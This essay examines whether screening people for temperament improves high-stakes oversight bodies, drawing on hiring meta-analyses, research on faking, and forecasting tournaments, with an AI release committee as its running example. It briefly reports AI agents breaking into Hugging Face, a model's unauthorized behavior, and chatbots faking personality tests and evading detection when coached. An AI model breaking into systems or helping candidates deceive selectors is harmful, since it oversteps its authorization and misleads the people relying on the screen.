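# Does screening people for temperament improve the judgment of high-stakes oversight bodies?

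## What a temperament screen is and how to tell whether it works

A temperament screen is a procedure for choosing people partly by their temperament, or disposition, meaning their stable tendencies in feeling, thinking and acting. These include how patient they are, how well they hold their temper and how they react to evidence that they are wrong, but not their knowledge, skill or political opinions. Police forces, intelligence services and some judiciaries screen candidates for temperament, and American trial lawyers attempt a rough version when they pick jurors. The question here is whether such screens improve the decisions of oversight bodies, which are small groups with authority to review, approve, block or judge the acts of others.

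One such decision is whether to release an AI model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of a few directors from its nonprofit parent's board, which OpenAI says has authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

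Suppose a member of this committee receives the file on a similar model. The engineers think the remaining faults are small, the sales staff have a launch date, and the test results are mixed. What sort of person should read that file, and could anyone have identified them beforehand?

### What temperament is not

Competence is the trait easiest to confuse with temperament, because both make a candidate look impressive. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee, it pointed to his government work on evaluating frontier AI models. That work is good evidence that he can understand the material the committee reviews, but it doesn't show how he behaves when everyone around him wants a quick decision.

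A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, so a personality test would miss it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured, points out that two new directors run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. Such a director would still have a conflict even if they were the calmest and fairest person on the board. Disclosure and recusal deal with conflicts of this kind.

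Ideology is harder to separate from temperament. A member who believes that AI development should slow down will vote for delay more often than one who doesn't, whatever their temperaments. But some dispositions correlate with political views. One is authoritarianism, a disposition to defer to established authority and to favour punishing those who break its rules. A screen that measures it will also sort people by politics to some extent.

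Employers often screen candidates with tests that clinicians built to detect mental disorders in patients. These tests may identify a candidate who is seriously unwell, but most candidates are not, and among healthy people the tests reveal little about who will weigh evidence well. Many people with a diagnosis also have sound judgment.

### Describing and measuring it

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: openness (curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas), conscientiousness (self-control, diligence and attention to detail), extraversion (boldness, energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other distress). Each is a continuous scale, with most people near the middle. None of the five is the same as good judgment. For example, an agreeable committee member might listen well but also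 give way too easily. Researchers therefore also study narrower dispositions that relate more directly to the work, such as actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and revising that view in response.

The cheapest way to measure temperament is self-report, in which candidates rate how well statements such as "I stay calm under pressure" describe them. It is also the easiest to fake, because candidates can give the answers that make them look suitable instead of the true ones. Ratings by colleagues avoid candidates' bias about themselves, but candidates who choose their own raters will tend to choose friends. Interviewers can follow up on evasive answers, but they see candidates for only an hour, on their best behavior, and some favor people who resemble themselves.

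Records of past conduct, such as complaints, disciplinary findings or a history of changing course when the facts changed, are harder to fake, but they favor people who have already held posts where such conduct is recorded. In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the job and assessors score it. For the AI committee, assessors could give each candidate an old release file, add an awkward test result halfway through, and watch how they respond. The score would mix temperament with competence, which makes temperament harder to study on its own but may not matter to whoever has to fill the seat.

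### What a weak screen buys

Testing whether a screen works requires a criterion, the later outcome that the screen is meant to predict. The validity coefficient, written *r*, is the correlation between scores on the screen and the criterion, from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect prediction). If *r* is 0.2, candidates who score one standard deviation above average on the screen will average 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on the criterion. (The standard deviation measures spread; about two thirds of people lie within one of the average.) Hiring researchers find correlations of about 0.2 for the better personality scales.

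An *r* of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation between people, since the share is *r* squared. That sounds close to worthless. Whether it is depends on how choosy the selectors can be. Suppose they take the top 10% of candidates:

1. Put screen scores and quality of judgment each on a scale with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that the two together follow the bell curve.
2. The top 10% of screen scores begin at 1.282.
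3. The average score of the people above that line is the height of the bell curve at the line divided by the share accepted: 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755.
4. Multiply by *r*: 0.2 × 1.755 = 0.35.

The chosen group judges about 0.35 standard deviations better than the whole pool. In general, the expected gain is *r* × φ(*z*) / *p*, where *p* is the share accepted, *z* is the cutoff and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*.

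The same assumptions give the share of people picked who judge better than the median candidate. A candidate with screen score *x* has an expected judgment of 0.2*x*, with a spread of √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98, around it. The chance that this person beats the median is therefore Φ(0.2*x* / 0.98), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given value. That chance is 60% at the cutoff and averages 64% over the whole top tenth, compared with 50% for picking at random. Taylor and Russell (1939) published tables of these shares for personnel managers and noted that a stronger test, with an *r* of 0.50, would raise the average to 84% when selectors take one candidate in ten.

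Taylor and Russell's main point was that a test of fixed validity becomes more useful as the selectors can afford to take a smaller share of applicants. With *r* held at 0.2:

| Rule | Average screen score of those accepted | Gain in average judgment | Share above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the top 10% | 1.755 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Accept the top 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Reject the bottom 10% | 0.195 | 0.04 | 52% |

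The gain in the last row is small because the screen rejects only a tenth of the pool. Those rejected judge 0.35 below average as a group, so the nine tenths who stay average 0.35 / 9, or 0.04, above the whole pool.

The top row shows a real but modest gain for an individual seat. Someone from the top tenth would show better judgment than a randomly drawn candidate about 60% of the time. Out of 100 candidates, the screen admits about six of the 50 who are better than the median and turns away the other 44. To get this gain, a committee with four seats would also need forty willing candidates, all competent to begin with.

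### Screening out and selecting in

The first and last rows of the table correspond to selecting in, which picks the few candidates who look best, and screening out, which rejects the few who look unfit. EBSCO's *Police psychology* describes both in American police recruitment, where some departments screen out applicants who cannot tolerate stress or are prejudiced against groups they would meet on the job, and others select in applicants with qualities they want, for instance because they practise community policing.

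On the arithmetic above, screening out barely moves the average. Its defenders can reply that its value lies in catching the rare disastrous member, since one person who leaks documents or bullies colleagues may do more damage than three slightly wiser members can repair. This is a fair argument, but when the base rate (the share of candidates who really have the fault) is low, even a respectable test flags more sound people (false positives) than unsound ones. This problem is especially severe in the vetting of spies. With *r* at 0.2, about 36% of the people in the rejected bottom tenth would have judged better than the median.

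### Why a screen can look worse than it is

Selectors see how people perform only after admitting them, which creates range restriction. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, a study of UK medical school admissions, describes how selectors take the higher scorers from applicants with a wide range of scores, leaving entrants with a higher average and a narrower spread. The range had already narrowed before selection, because people decide for themselves whether to apply. Among entrants who all scored well, the remaining differences in score are small and predict little.

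If a committee admits only the top tenth on a screen with a true *r* of 0.2, the spread of scores among those admitted shrinks to about 41% of the original, and the correlation within that group falls to about 0.08. An honest evaluator could easily conclude that the screen is useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

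Statisticians can correct for this by comparing the spread among those admitted with that among all applicants. If the first is half the second, the correction roughly doubles a small correlation. But *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* argues that few of the original studies reported the figures needed, so researchers have to extrapolate them from elsewhere. Because a corrected correlation then rests partly on estimates rather than measurements, a reader should ask for the uncorrected one as well.

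Noise in the criterion also lowers the correlation. When two supervisors would rate the same employee differently, no test can predict either rating well. If half of the variation in the ratings is noise, a true *r* of 0.2 shows up as 0.14. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* notes that ratings are generally less reliable among people already in a job than across all potential employees, because people in the job are more alike. Their similarity therefore lowers the correlation further by making the ratings noisier.

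### Scoring good judgment

Supervisors' ratings are at least plentiful, whereas an oversight body may make only a handful of grave decisions a year. The chair of OpenAI's committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, the public does not know when or why the committee used these powers. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether its decisions were right.

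More openness would help only so far, because no one can observe what would have happened under a different decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, delayed its latest model by six weeks to build better safeguards. If the model then behaves well, the delay may have been the reason, or the model may have been fine without it. A release that causes no harm is equally ambiguous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes the company's case for releasing an earlier Astra model after some weeks of delay. It describes retrospective tests from which OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have prevented a July incident in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Such tests are about as close as anyone gets to observing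 the alternative, but OpenAI ran these itself and had the most at stake in the result.

Even if evaluators knew which decisions were right, a small number of decisions would not reliably show which members have better judgment. If one member is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and each makes ten decisions, the weaker member will match or beat the stronger about 40% of the time. Committees also decide together, so outsiders often cannot tell who argued for what.

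Researchers therefore use substitutes: how accurately members forecast events whose outcomes become known, whether their verdicts survive appeal, whether they agree with a panel of experts who review the same file, or whether they follow a good procedure, such as asking for missing data. These measures are reasonable but indirect. Experts on a panel can share a blind spot, and an appeal court can be wrong.

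### Accuracy, leaning and conduct

The choice of substitute matters because a screen may predict any of three different things. It may predict accuracy, meaning forecasts that come true or verdicts that hold up. It may predict which way a person leans, such as toward delay or conviction. Or it may predict conduct, such as courtesy, punctuality, discretion or loyalty.

A member's leaning can be mistaken for accuracy when people look at only one kind of error. Imagine 100 models awaiting release, 20 of them dangerous. Member A delays 16 of the dangerous models and 16 of the 80 safe ones. Member B delays 19 of the dangerous models and 39 of the safe ones. By the standard measure psychologists use in studies of detection, the two tell dangerous models from safe ones equally well, but B demands less evidence before delaying a release. B therefore catches three more dangerous models and needlessly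 delays 23 more safe ones. Anyone who counts only the disasters averted will think B is the better guardian.

That may be worthwhile. If one dangerous release would be catastrophic, a sensible designer would want B's threshold. But the designer can set that threshold openly, by writing into the rules how much evidence of safety a release requires, and the public can then debate it. A screen for "cautious temperament" would get the same result by filling the committee with people like B, while being presented as a way to improve judgment. Someone who wanted quick releases could instead use a screen for "decisiveness" to select people who require less evidence.

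Good conduct matters in its own right, since a committee whose members leak or shout will not get much done. It is also by far the easiest of the three to observe, because complaints and dismissals leave records and good decisions mostly don't. People may therefore be tempted to validate a screen against conduct and then advertise it as a test of judgment. Substituting loyalty for judgment could do harm, because a member who scores well for loyalty to the organization may be the least willing to tell it to stop.

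## Personality tests in hiring

The correlation of 0.2 in the worked example above comes from research on hiring. Employers have tested job applicants for decades and can check how well the people they hired did the job, so psychologists know more about temperament screens in ordinary workplaces than anywhere else. Researchers usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings.

### How researchers pool the studies

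A single company rarely employs enough people in one job to measure a weak correlation. In a sample of 100 employees, a true correlation of 0.2 will often come out as 0.1 or 0.3 by chance. Researchers therefore use meta-analysis. They gather every study they can find that correlates a given kind of test with job performance and average the results, giving larger studies more weight. Then they adjust the average upward for noise in the supervisors' ratings and for range restriction. They also estimate how much the correlation really varies between workplaces after allowing for chance.

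The average could be too high, because a researcher who finds that a test predicts nothing may never publish the result, and a company that sells the test has little reason to. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel checked how stable the average for conscientiousness is and concluded that the literature overestimates it.

For two decades the standard summary of the validity of hiring methods was Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 paper, which has more than 6,500 citations. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021; in print 2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered most of the estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. They updated some of their figures in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column below gives the level that validity exceeds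 in about nine workplaces out of ten.

| Screen | 1998 estimate | Re-estimate | Exceeded in nine of ten workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness scale | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
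| Emotional stability scale | none | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Integrity tests ask about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, and often about past misconduct. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, so calm people score high. Newer studies have since further lowered the figure for cognitive ability tests, which measure general reasoning, to 0.23.

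### Why the older figures were too high

Correcting for range restriction requires the spread of test scores among both applicants and hires. Few studies report both, so meta-analysts took the average correction from those that did and applied it to the rest.

The studies reporting both figures are unusual because they tested applicants and then followed them into the job. About 80% of the studies in a typical meta-analysis instead tested people who already worked for the company and had been hired by some other route, such as an interview. Hiring had therefore hardly narrowed the spread of their test scores, so there was little to correct.

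Sackett and colleagues calculated the size of the difference. If a company hires half its applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired falls to 60% of the original, and the correction multiplies the correlation by about 1.67. If it hires by another method that correlates 0.5 with the test, which is about as high as such correlations go, the spread stays at 90% or more unless the company takes fewer than one applicant in ten. The correction should then raise the correlation by only about a tenth. A correlation of 0.18 would become 0.30 under the old practice and 0.20 under the new one.

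The researchers admitted that they had used the faulty method themselves and taught it to their students. One of the journal's reviewers opened by asking, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago?" The researchers now leave a correlation uncorrected when nobody knows how much the range of scores had narrowed. This is cautious, so some of the new figures may be slightly too low.

The re-estimate is less damaging to hiring as a whole than to any one test, because employers can combine several. Sackett and colleagues computed the validity of every possible combination of five screens (cognitive ability, conscientiousness, life-history questionnaires, structured interviews and integrity tests). The re-estimate lowered their average validity only from 0.51 to 0.47.

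It does change which screens look best, with methods that resemble the job near the top and general measures of personality lower. Even within personality testing, scales do better when their questions ask how people behave at work instead of in general. With that change, the validity of emotional stability scales rises from 0.09 to 0.23, and that of conscientiousness scales from 0.21 to 0.25. For an oversight body, this favors exercises like the old release file described earlier over a questionnaire about patience. Using the last section's arithmetic, picking the top tenth on a work sample would gain 0.58 standard deviations of rated performance, compared with 0.37 for a conscientiousness scale. A structured interview would gain 0.74, but that may not come from measuring temperament, since a good interviewer also learns how much the candidate knows.

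The methods most boards use to choose their members have low validity in the table, at 0.19 for an informal conversation and almost zero for years of experience.

### The 2007 dispute

In 1965 Robert Guion and Richard Gottier reviewed twelve years of studies on personality tests in hiring and found it hard to recommend them "with a clear conscience". That view held until 1991, when two meta-analyses persuaded many researchers that the tests' correlations with job performance, once corrected, were large enough to be useful. Interest in the tests then grew quickly.

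Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, recommended that employers think again about using published self-report tests to select people. They argued that applicants will always be able to fake their answers, but that the larger problem was how little even honest answers predict. Five of the six authors were former editors of the field's two main journals. Between them they had handled more than 7,000 manuscripts, and none had made a career of promoting or attacking the tests. They did not say that temperament is irrelevant to work, and they asked researchers to look for other ways of measuring it.

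Deniz Ones and colleagues replied in the same journal later that year. They objected that judging one trait at a time understates what a test can do, since an employer can combine scores on several traits. They also argued that faking did little to reduce the tests' validity.

The re-estimated validities of the five broad traits are 0.21 for conscientiousness, 0.11 for extraversion, 0.10 for agreeableness, 0.09 for emotional stability and 0.06 for openness. If the traits were unrelated, the best combination would have a validity of about 0.28, the square root of the sum of their squares. Real traits overlap, so the combined validity would usually be lower. Ones and colleagues were therefore right that a combination does better than the best single trait, and Morgeson and colleagues were right that the result is still small. Much of the disagreement was over whether a correlation between 0.2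 and 0.3 is useful, which depends on how selective the employer can be and what other selection methods it could use.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the link between personality and performance is modest. PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* describes a review in which Zell and Lesick pooled 54 meta-analyses covering 554,778 people and found small associations with performance. The effect of conscientiousness was at least 46% larger than that of any other trait. *Personality and job performance* (2025) also ranks conscientiousness first, and adds that a six-trait model explains more than the usual five-trait one. The sixth trait is honesty-humility, a disposition to be sincere and not to exploit people, which has obvious appeal when choosing members of an oversight body.

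### What faking costs

Both sides in 2007 treated faking as a secondary matter. On this they look too relaxed.

People can fake their answers on personality tests. In the 2007 paper, Michael Campion reviewed 112 articles on faking. Thirty-nine examined whether people could distort their scores when they tried, and virtually all of them found that they could. Real applicants distort their scores less than volunteers told to fake. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with nothing at stake. They scored moderately higher as applicants, and the gap was larger when they took the test as applicants first.

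If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but people differ in how much they exaggerate. Take the earlier committee with four seats and forty candidates, and suppose that ten candidates raise their scores by half a standard deviation but are otherwise like the other thirty. If the committee fills its seats from the top of the list, those ten will take about 1.7 seats on average, instead of the one they would get without exaggerating. If half the candidates could get in, the exaggerators' share of the seats would fall from 44% to 32%. Faking is therefore worst for employers with few places and many applicants, such as a small oversight body.

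Two meta-analyses from 2025 measured how much validity personality tests lose when people have a reason to look good. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, used 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one group answered honestly and the other was either applying for a job or had been told by researchers to fake. Validity in the motivated group was 64% to 72% of its level in the honest group, depending on the trait. The largest losses were for conscientiousness and emotional stability, which are close to what most people mean by a good temperament.

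In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found a validity of 0.17 when little was at stake and 0.13 when a job was at stake. The gap was wider when they compared only matched studies (0.27 against 0.12). However, *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) found that the test predicted performance about equally well for employees and applicants at two large financial institutions, even though the applicants showed signs of managing their image. Each comparison included nearly 3,000 people.

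Most evidence still points to a loss of about a third in validity. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* that validity declines but the tests keep some predictive value. If most of the studies behind the 0.21 for conscientiousness tested current employees, as is usual, the validity for applicants is probably lower. Applying the ratios from Speer and colleagues would put it between 0.13 and 0.15. Choosing the top tenth of applicants would then gain about a quarter of a standard deviation.

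Faking also changes what a test measures. McGee and McGee (2023), in *Whoever you want me to be*, had people take personality tests in a laboratory with and without an incentive to misrepresent themselves. Their scores under the two conditions had only a weak to moderate correlation. When a job advertisement asked for an extrovert, people with higher IQs scored as more extroverted, and when it asked for an introvert they scored as less so. The employer had wanted to learn about sociability and was partly learning who had read the advertisement carefully. (ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), from a test developer, reports the more cheerful view that working out what an assessor wants may itself be a useful skill. That may hold for a sales job. It is a poor argument for choosing people who are supposed to resist pressure.)

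### Remedies

Employers have tried to detect applicants who fake their answers on personality tests. Campion found 33 articles on detection, of which 12 reported some success, 7 reported none, and the rest only proposed methods. He concluded that no technique solved the problem.

Forced-choice tests are meant to make faking harder. Candidates choose between statements that sound about equally attractive, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm in a crisis", so they cannot agree with everything flattering. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis of such tests in high-stakes settings, found that some formats resist faking, including one in which candidates pick the single statement that fits them best. But scores rose more on traits that clearly mattered for the job. *Forced-choice pre-employment personality assessment* found that applicants inflated their scores less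 on a forced-choice test than on an ordinary one, but people the researchers told to fake could raise their scores about as much on either. The format seems to reduce casual exaggeration more than deliberate faking.

A 2011 meta-analysis by In-Sue Oh and colleagues found that observers' ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance better than that person's own ratings. But a friend may exaggerate when an appointment depends on the rating, so observers' ratings may also predict performance less well in this setting than in research.

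### Candidates with chatbots

Until recently, a candidate needed some insight to fake a personality test well. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave two personality tests to several AI language models and compared their scores with those of students. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than 99.6% of the students on a test that people find easy to fake and 91.8% on one that is harder to fake. Most of the other models managed the easy test but struggled with the hard one.

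In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT in each of two experiments. Without coaching, ChatGPT was not consistently better than the humans at faking. The researchers also tried to detect the faking, partly with an overclaiming questionnaire, which asks people how familiar they are with various things, some of which don't exist. Coaching made ChatGPT less likely to claim familiarity with the nonexistent things, which suggests that a candidate who gives a chatbot the right advice can avoid being caught this way.

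Reece Akhtar reports another study by Phillips and Robie, of 655 business students, in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?*. Language models again produced better profiles than the students did, but forced-choice questions reduced their advantage. Akhtar runs Deeper Signals, which sells forced-choice tests.

Candidates may not be using chatbots much on hiring tests, or may not be gaining much from them. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared scores from real job applicants before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Akhtar, the data cover more than a million people and span 27 months on each side of the release. Average scores on one personality test and two cognitive tests barely changed. Scores also showed no meaningful rise among younger applicants, who use chatbots more and so were the most likely to have gained.

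This is good evidence that the average applicant's score did not jump, but there are reasons not to rely on it for an oversight body. The data stop in early 2025, and the models have improved greatly since. The personality test showed one question at a time, which made copying questions into a chatbot tedious. The average could also stay about the same if applicants who used to exaggerate unaided now ask a chatbot to do it. Most importantly, these people were applying for ordinary jobs. Someone who wants one of four seats on a powerful committee has more reason to prepare, and perhaps a sponsor willing to pay for it.

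### What a supervisor's rating leaves out

Even a perfect correlation between personality scores and supervisors' ratings would not show whether screening improves oversight bodies. A supervisor rates one employee, whose work is mostly routine and who has good reason to please the supervisor. Members of an oversight body make a few hard decisions together and must sometimes displease people who want a different answer. Diligence probably helps in both settings, since both require careful reading. But the meta-analyses measure individual performance, so they do not show that a group of people with high scores decides better than a group with average scores.

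Evidence on senior people is thinner, and test companies produce a good deal of it. *Personality and good business judgement* (2025) covers 2,342 working adults, about 65% of them managers or executives. One author works for Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells the tests and supplied the data. Personality traits together explained about 5% of the differences in business reasoning, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Calmer people and those who enjoy learning reasoned slightly better. People who scored high on prudence, Hogan's nearest equivalent to conscientiousness, reasoned slightly worse.

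The managers were scored on a 24-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which correlates strongly with ordinary intelligence tests but doesn't record any decision they made. More prudent managers scored slightly lower, which is awkward for anyone designing a screen, because conscientiousness is the trait that best predicts supervisors' ratings. One explanation is that less able people become more methodical to compensate. Selection could also produce the pattern, since people who reason less well must have had some other strength to become managers, and diligence is an obvious candidate. Either way, whether the trait looks like an asset depends on whether people are judged by their boss's opinion or by how often they get the answer right. To find out which dispositions go with being right, researchers need a task whose answers eventually become known, which is why they have studied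 actively open-minded thinking among forecasters.

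## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of future events, and the organizers score the estimates against what happened, without using supervisors' opinions. Most of the evidence on what accurate forecasters are like comes from research that began with one such tournament, which the US government funded to learn how to improve intelligence analysis.

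### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups recruited their own forecasters and competed to make the most accurate predictions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania.

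Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast in both of the project's first two years. They had volunteered after hearing of the project through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs or friends. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. About 83% were men and 64% had postgraduate training. They scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The project paid them a few hundred dollars for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

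IARPA chose the 199 questions. One asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, and another whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt within a particular two-month period. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their estimates during that time.

The organizers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. For a question with two outcomes, it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance, and so a 25% chance of not happening, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens and (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way.

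Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*). The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 75% but announces 100% to sound decisive should expect a worse score, 0.5 instead of 0.375. On a personality questionnaire, by contrast, people can usually improve their score by giving flattering but false answers.

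The volunteers averaged 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. Luck does not explain the differences among the volunteers. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions.

### What the accurate forecasters had in common

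The table gives the correlations that Mellers and colleagues found, with the signs turned round so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Type | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of updating (forecasts per question) | Behavior in the tournament | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | Behavior in the tournament | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | Assigned by the researchers | 0.30 |
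| Fluid intelligence (several tests combined) | Tested beforehand | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | Tested each year | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | Assigned by the researchers | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Tested beforehand | 0.10 |
| Need for closure (wanting a quick, definite answer) | Tested beforehand | −0.03 |

Fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing piece in a pattern) and political knowledge are forms of competence. Actively open-minded thinking is the temperament measure with the best claim to predict sound judgment, but its correlation with forecasting accuracy was only 0.10. In a regression that also included intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, it did not significantly improve the prediction.

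The scale had only seven items and a reliability of 0.65, but correcting for the imperfect reliability raises the correlation only to about 0.12. The volunteers also averaged 5.9 out of 7, so they differed little from one another, and the scale might predict more among the general public. But well-qualified candidates for an oversight body would probably score near the top too. The volunteers also had no reason to fake their answers, since the project did not use them to choose people. Candidates for a powerful seat would immediately see which answer to a question about considering opposing evidence would help them.

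Frequent updating looks like open-mindedness in practice, and its correlation with accuracy is five times as large as the questionnaire's. Part of this is an artifact of timing, because questions get easier as their closing dates approach and someone who returns to a question later knows more. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. People who said they welcomed contrary evidence revised their forecasts hardly more often than the rest, with a correlation of only 0.05 between questionnaire scores and updating frequency. Scores on the pattern puzzles had a higher correlation with updating frequency, at 0.17.

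Intelligence mattered less as forecasters gained experience. Scores on the intelligence puzzles correlated 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Members of an oversight body face so few decisions that they may never get past the early stage.

### Traits against a track record

IARPA ran a second competition in 2018 and 2019. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used it to study how long it takes a person's record to become more informative than their traits. The first season had 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts, and the second had 547 people whom the researchers paid.

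Actively open-minded thinking correlated with accuracy at between 0.15 and 0.20 among the volunteers, depending on how the researchers scored accuracy, and at between 0.00 and 0.04 among the paid workers. The second result is weak evidence against the trait as a predictor, because the scale's reliability in that group was only 0.24, meaning that people's answers to its items were barely consistent with one another. It still suggests that a scale that worked on enthusiasts may not work on other people. Intelligence tests predicted accuracy in both seasons.

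All the traits together, along with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the stronger predictor. The researchers then tested their predictions on questions that they had held back:

| Basis of the prediction | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits alone | 0.22 | 0.21 |
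| Track record alone | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once forecasters had a track record, knowing their traits added nothing. Traits did help when the researchers averaged about 200 volunteers' forecasts. Giving more weight to volunteers with promising traits improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.239, almost the same as weighting by track record. A weak signal about individuals is useful when its errors can cancel over hundreds of people, but they won't cancel over four seats on an oversight body.

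*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure for past accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's data, accuracy in one season correlated 0.70 with accuracy in the next. That correlation partly reflects persistence in answering questions, because the researchers multiplied each person's score by the share of the season's questions they had answered. Himmelstein and colleagues made no such adjustment and found correlations between the halves of a season of about 0.4 for volunteers and 0.5 to 0.7 for paid workers.

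The Good Judgment Project chose forecasters for its elite teams by their records, without using a personality test. Each year it moved the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into these teams. It identified them solely by their rank at the end of a season that lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

### A shorter test

Few appointing bodies can wait nine months for a forecasting record, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried to replace the record with a short test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, describes an exam of about one hour that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on it explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters.

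The hour is a little misleading, because the real questions still take time to resolve. A newsletter post on an earlier version, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* and written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, puts the wait at a month or more. In that version, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the differences. The full test is mostly a work sample, like the ones that did well in the hiring research, and the rest measures ability. It is good evidence that selectors can identify forecasters quickly, but it offers little support for choosing them by temperament.

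In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examined the reasoning tasks separately. A battery of 20 scores correlated about 0.7 with forecasting accuracy in samples of 170 and 1,194 people. One of the best tasks takes two or three minutes and correlated above 0.5 with accuracy by itself. It tests for denominator neglect, the habit of treating a 9-in-100 chance as better than a 1-in-10 chance because nine is the bigger number.

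That correlation is far above the 0.22 for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. The longer test battery must account for some of the gap. The sample probably does too, since the researchers recruited their first group on Facebook without requiring a degree, which leaves more room for people to differ. Participants also had to extend a series of numbers, such as a price, to a future date, and several of the tests involve much the same skill. I expect the correlation would be smaller for questions like whether a government will fall.

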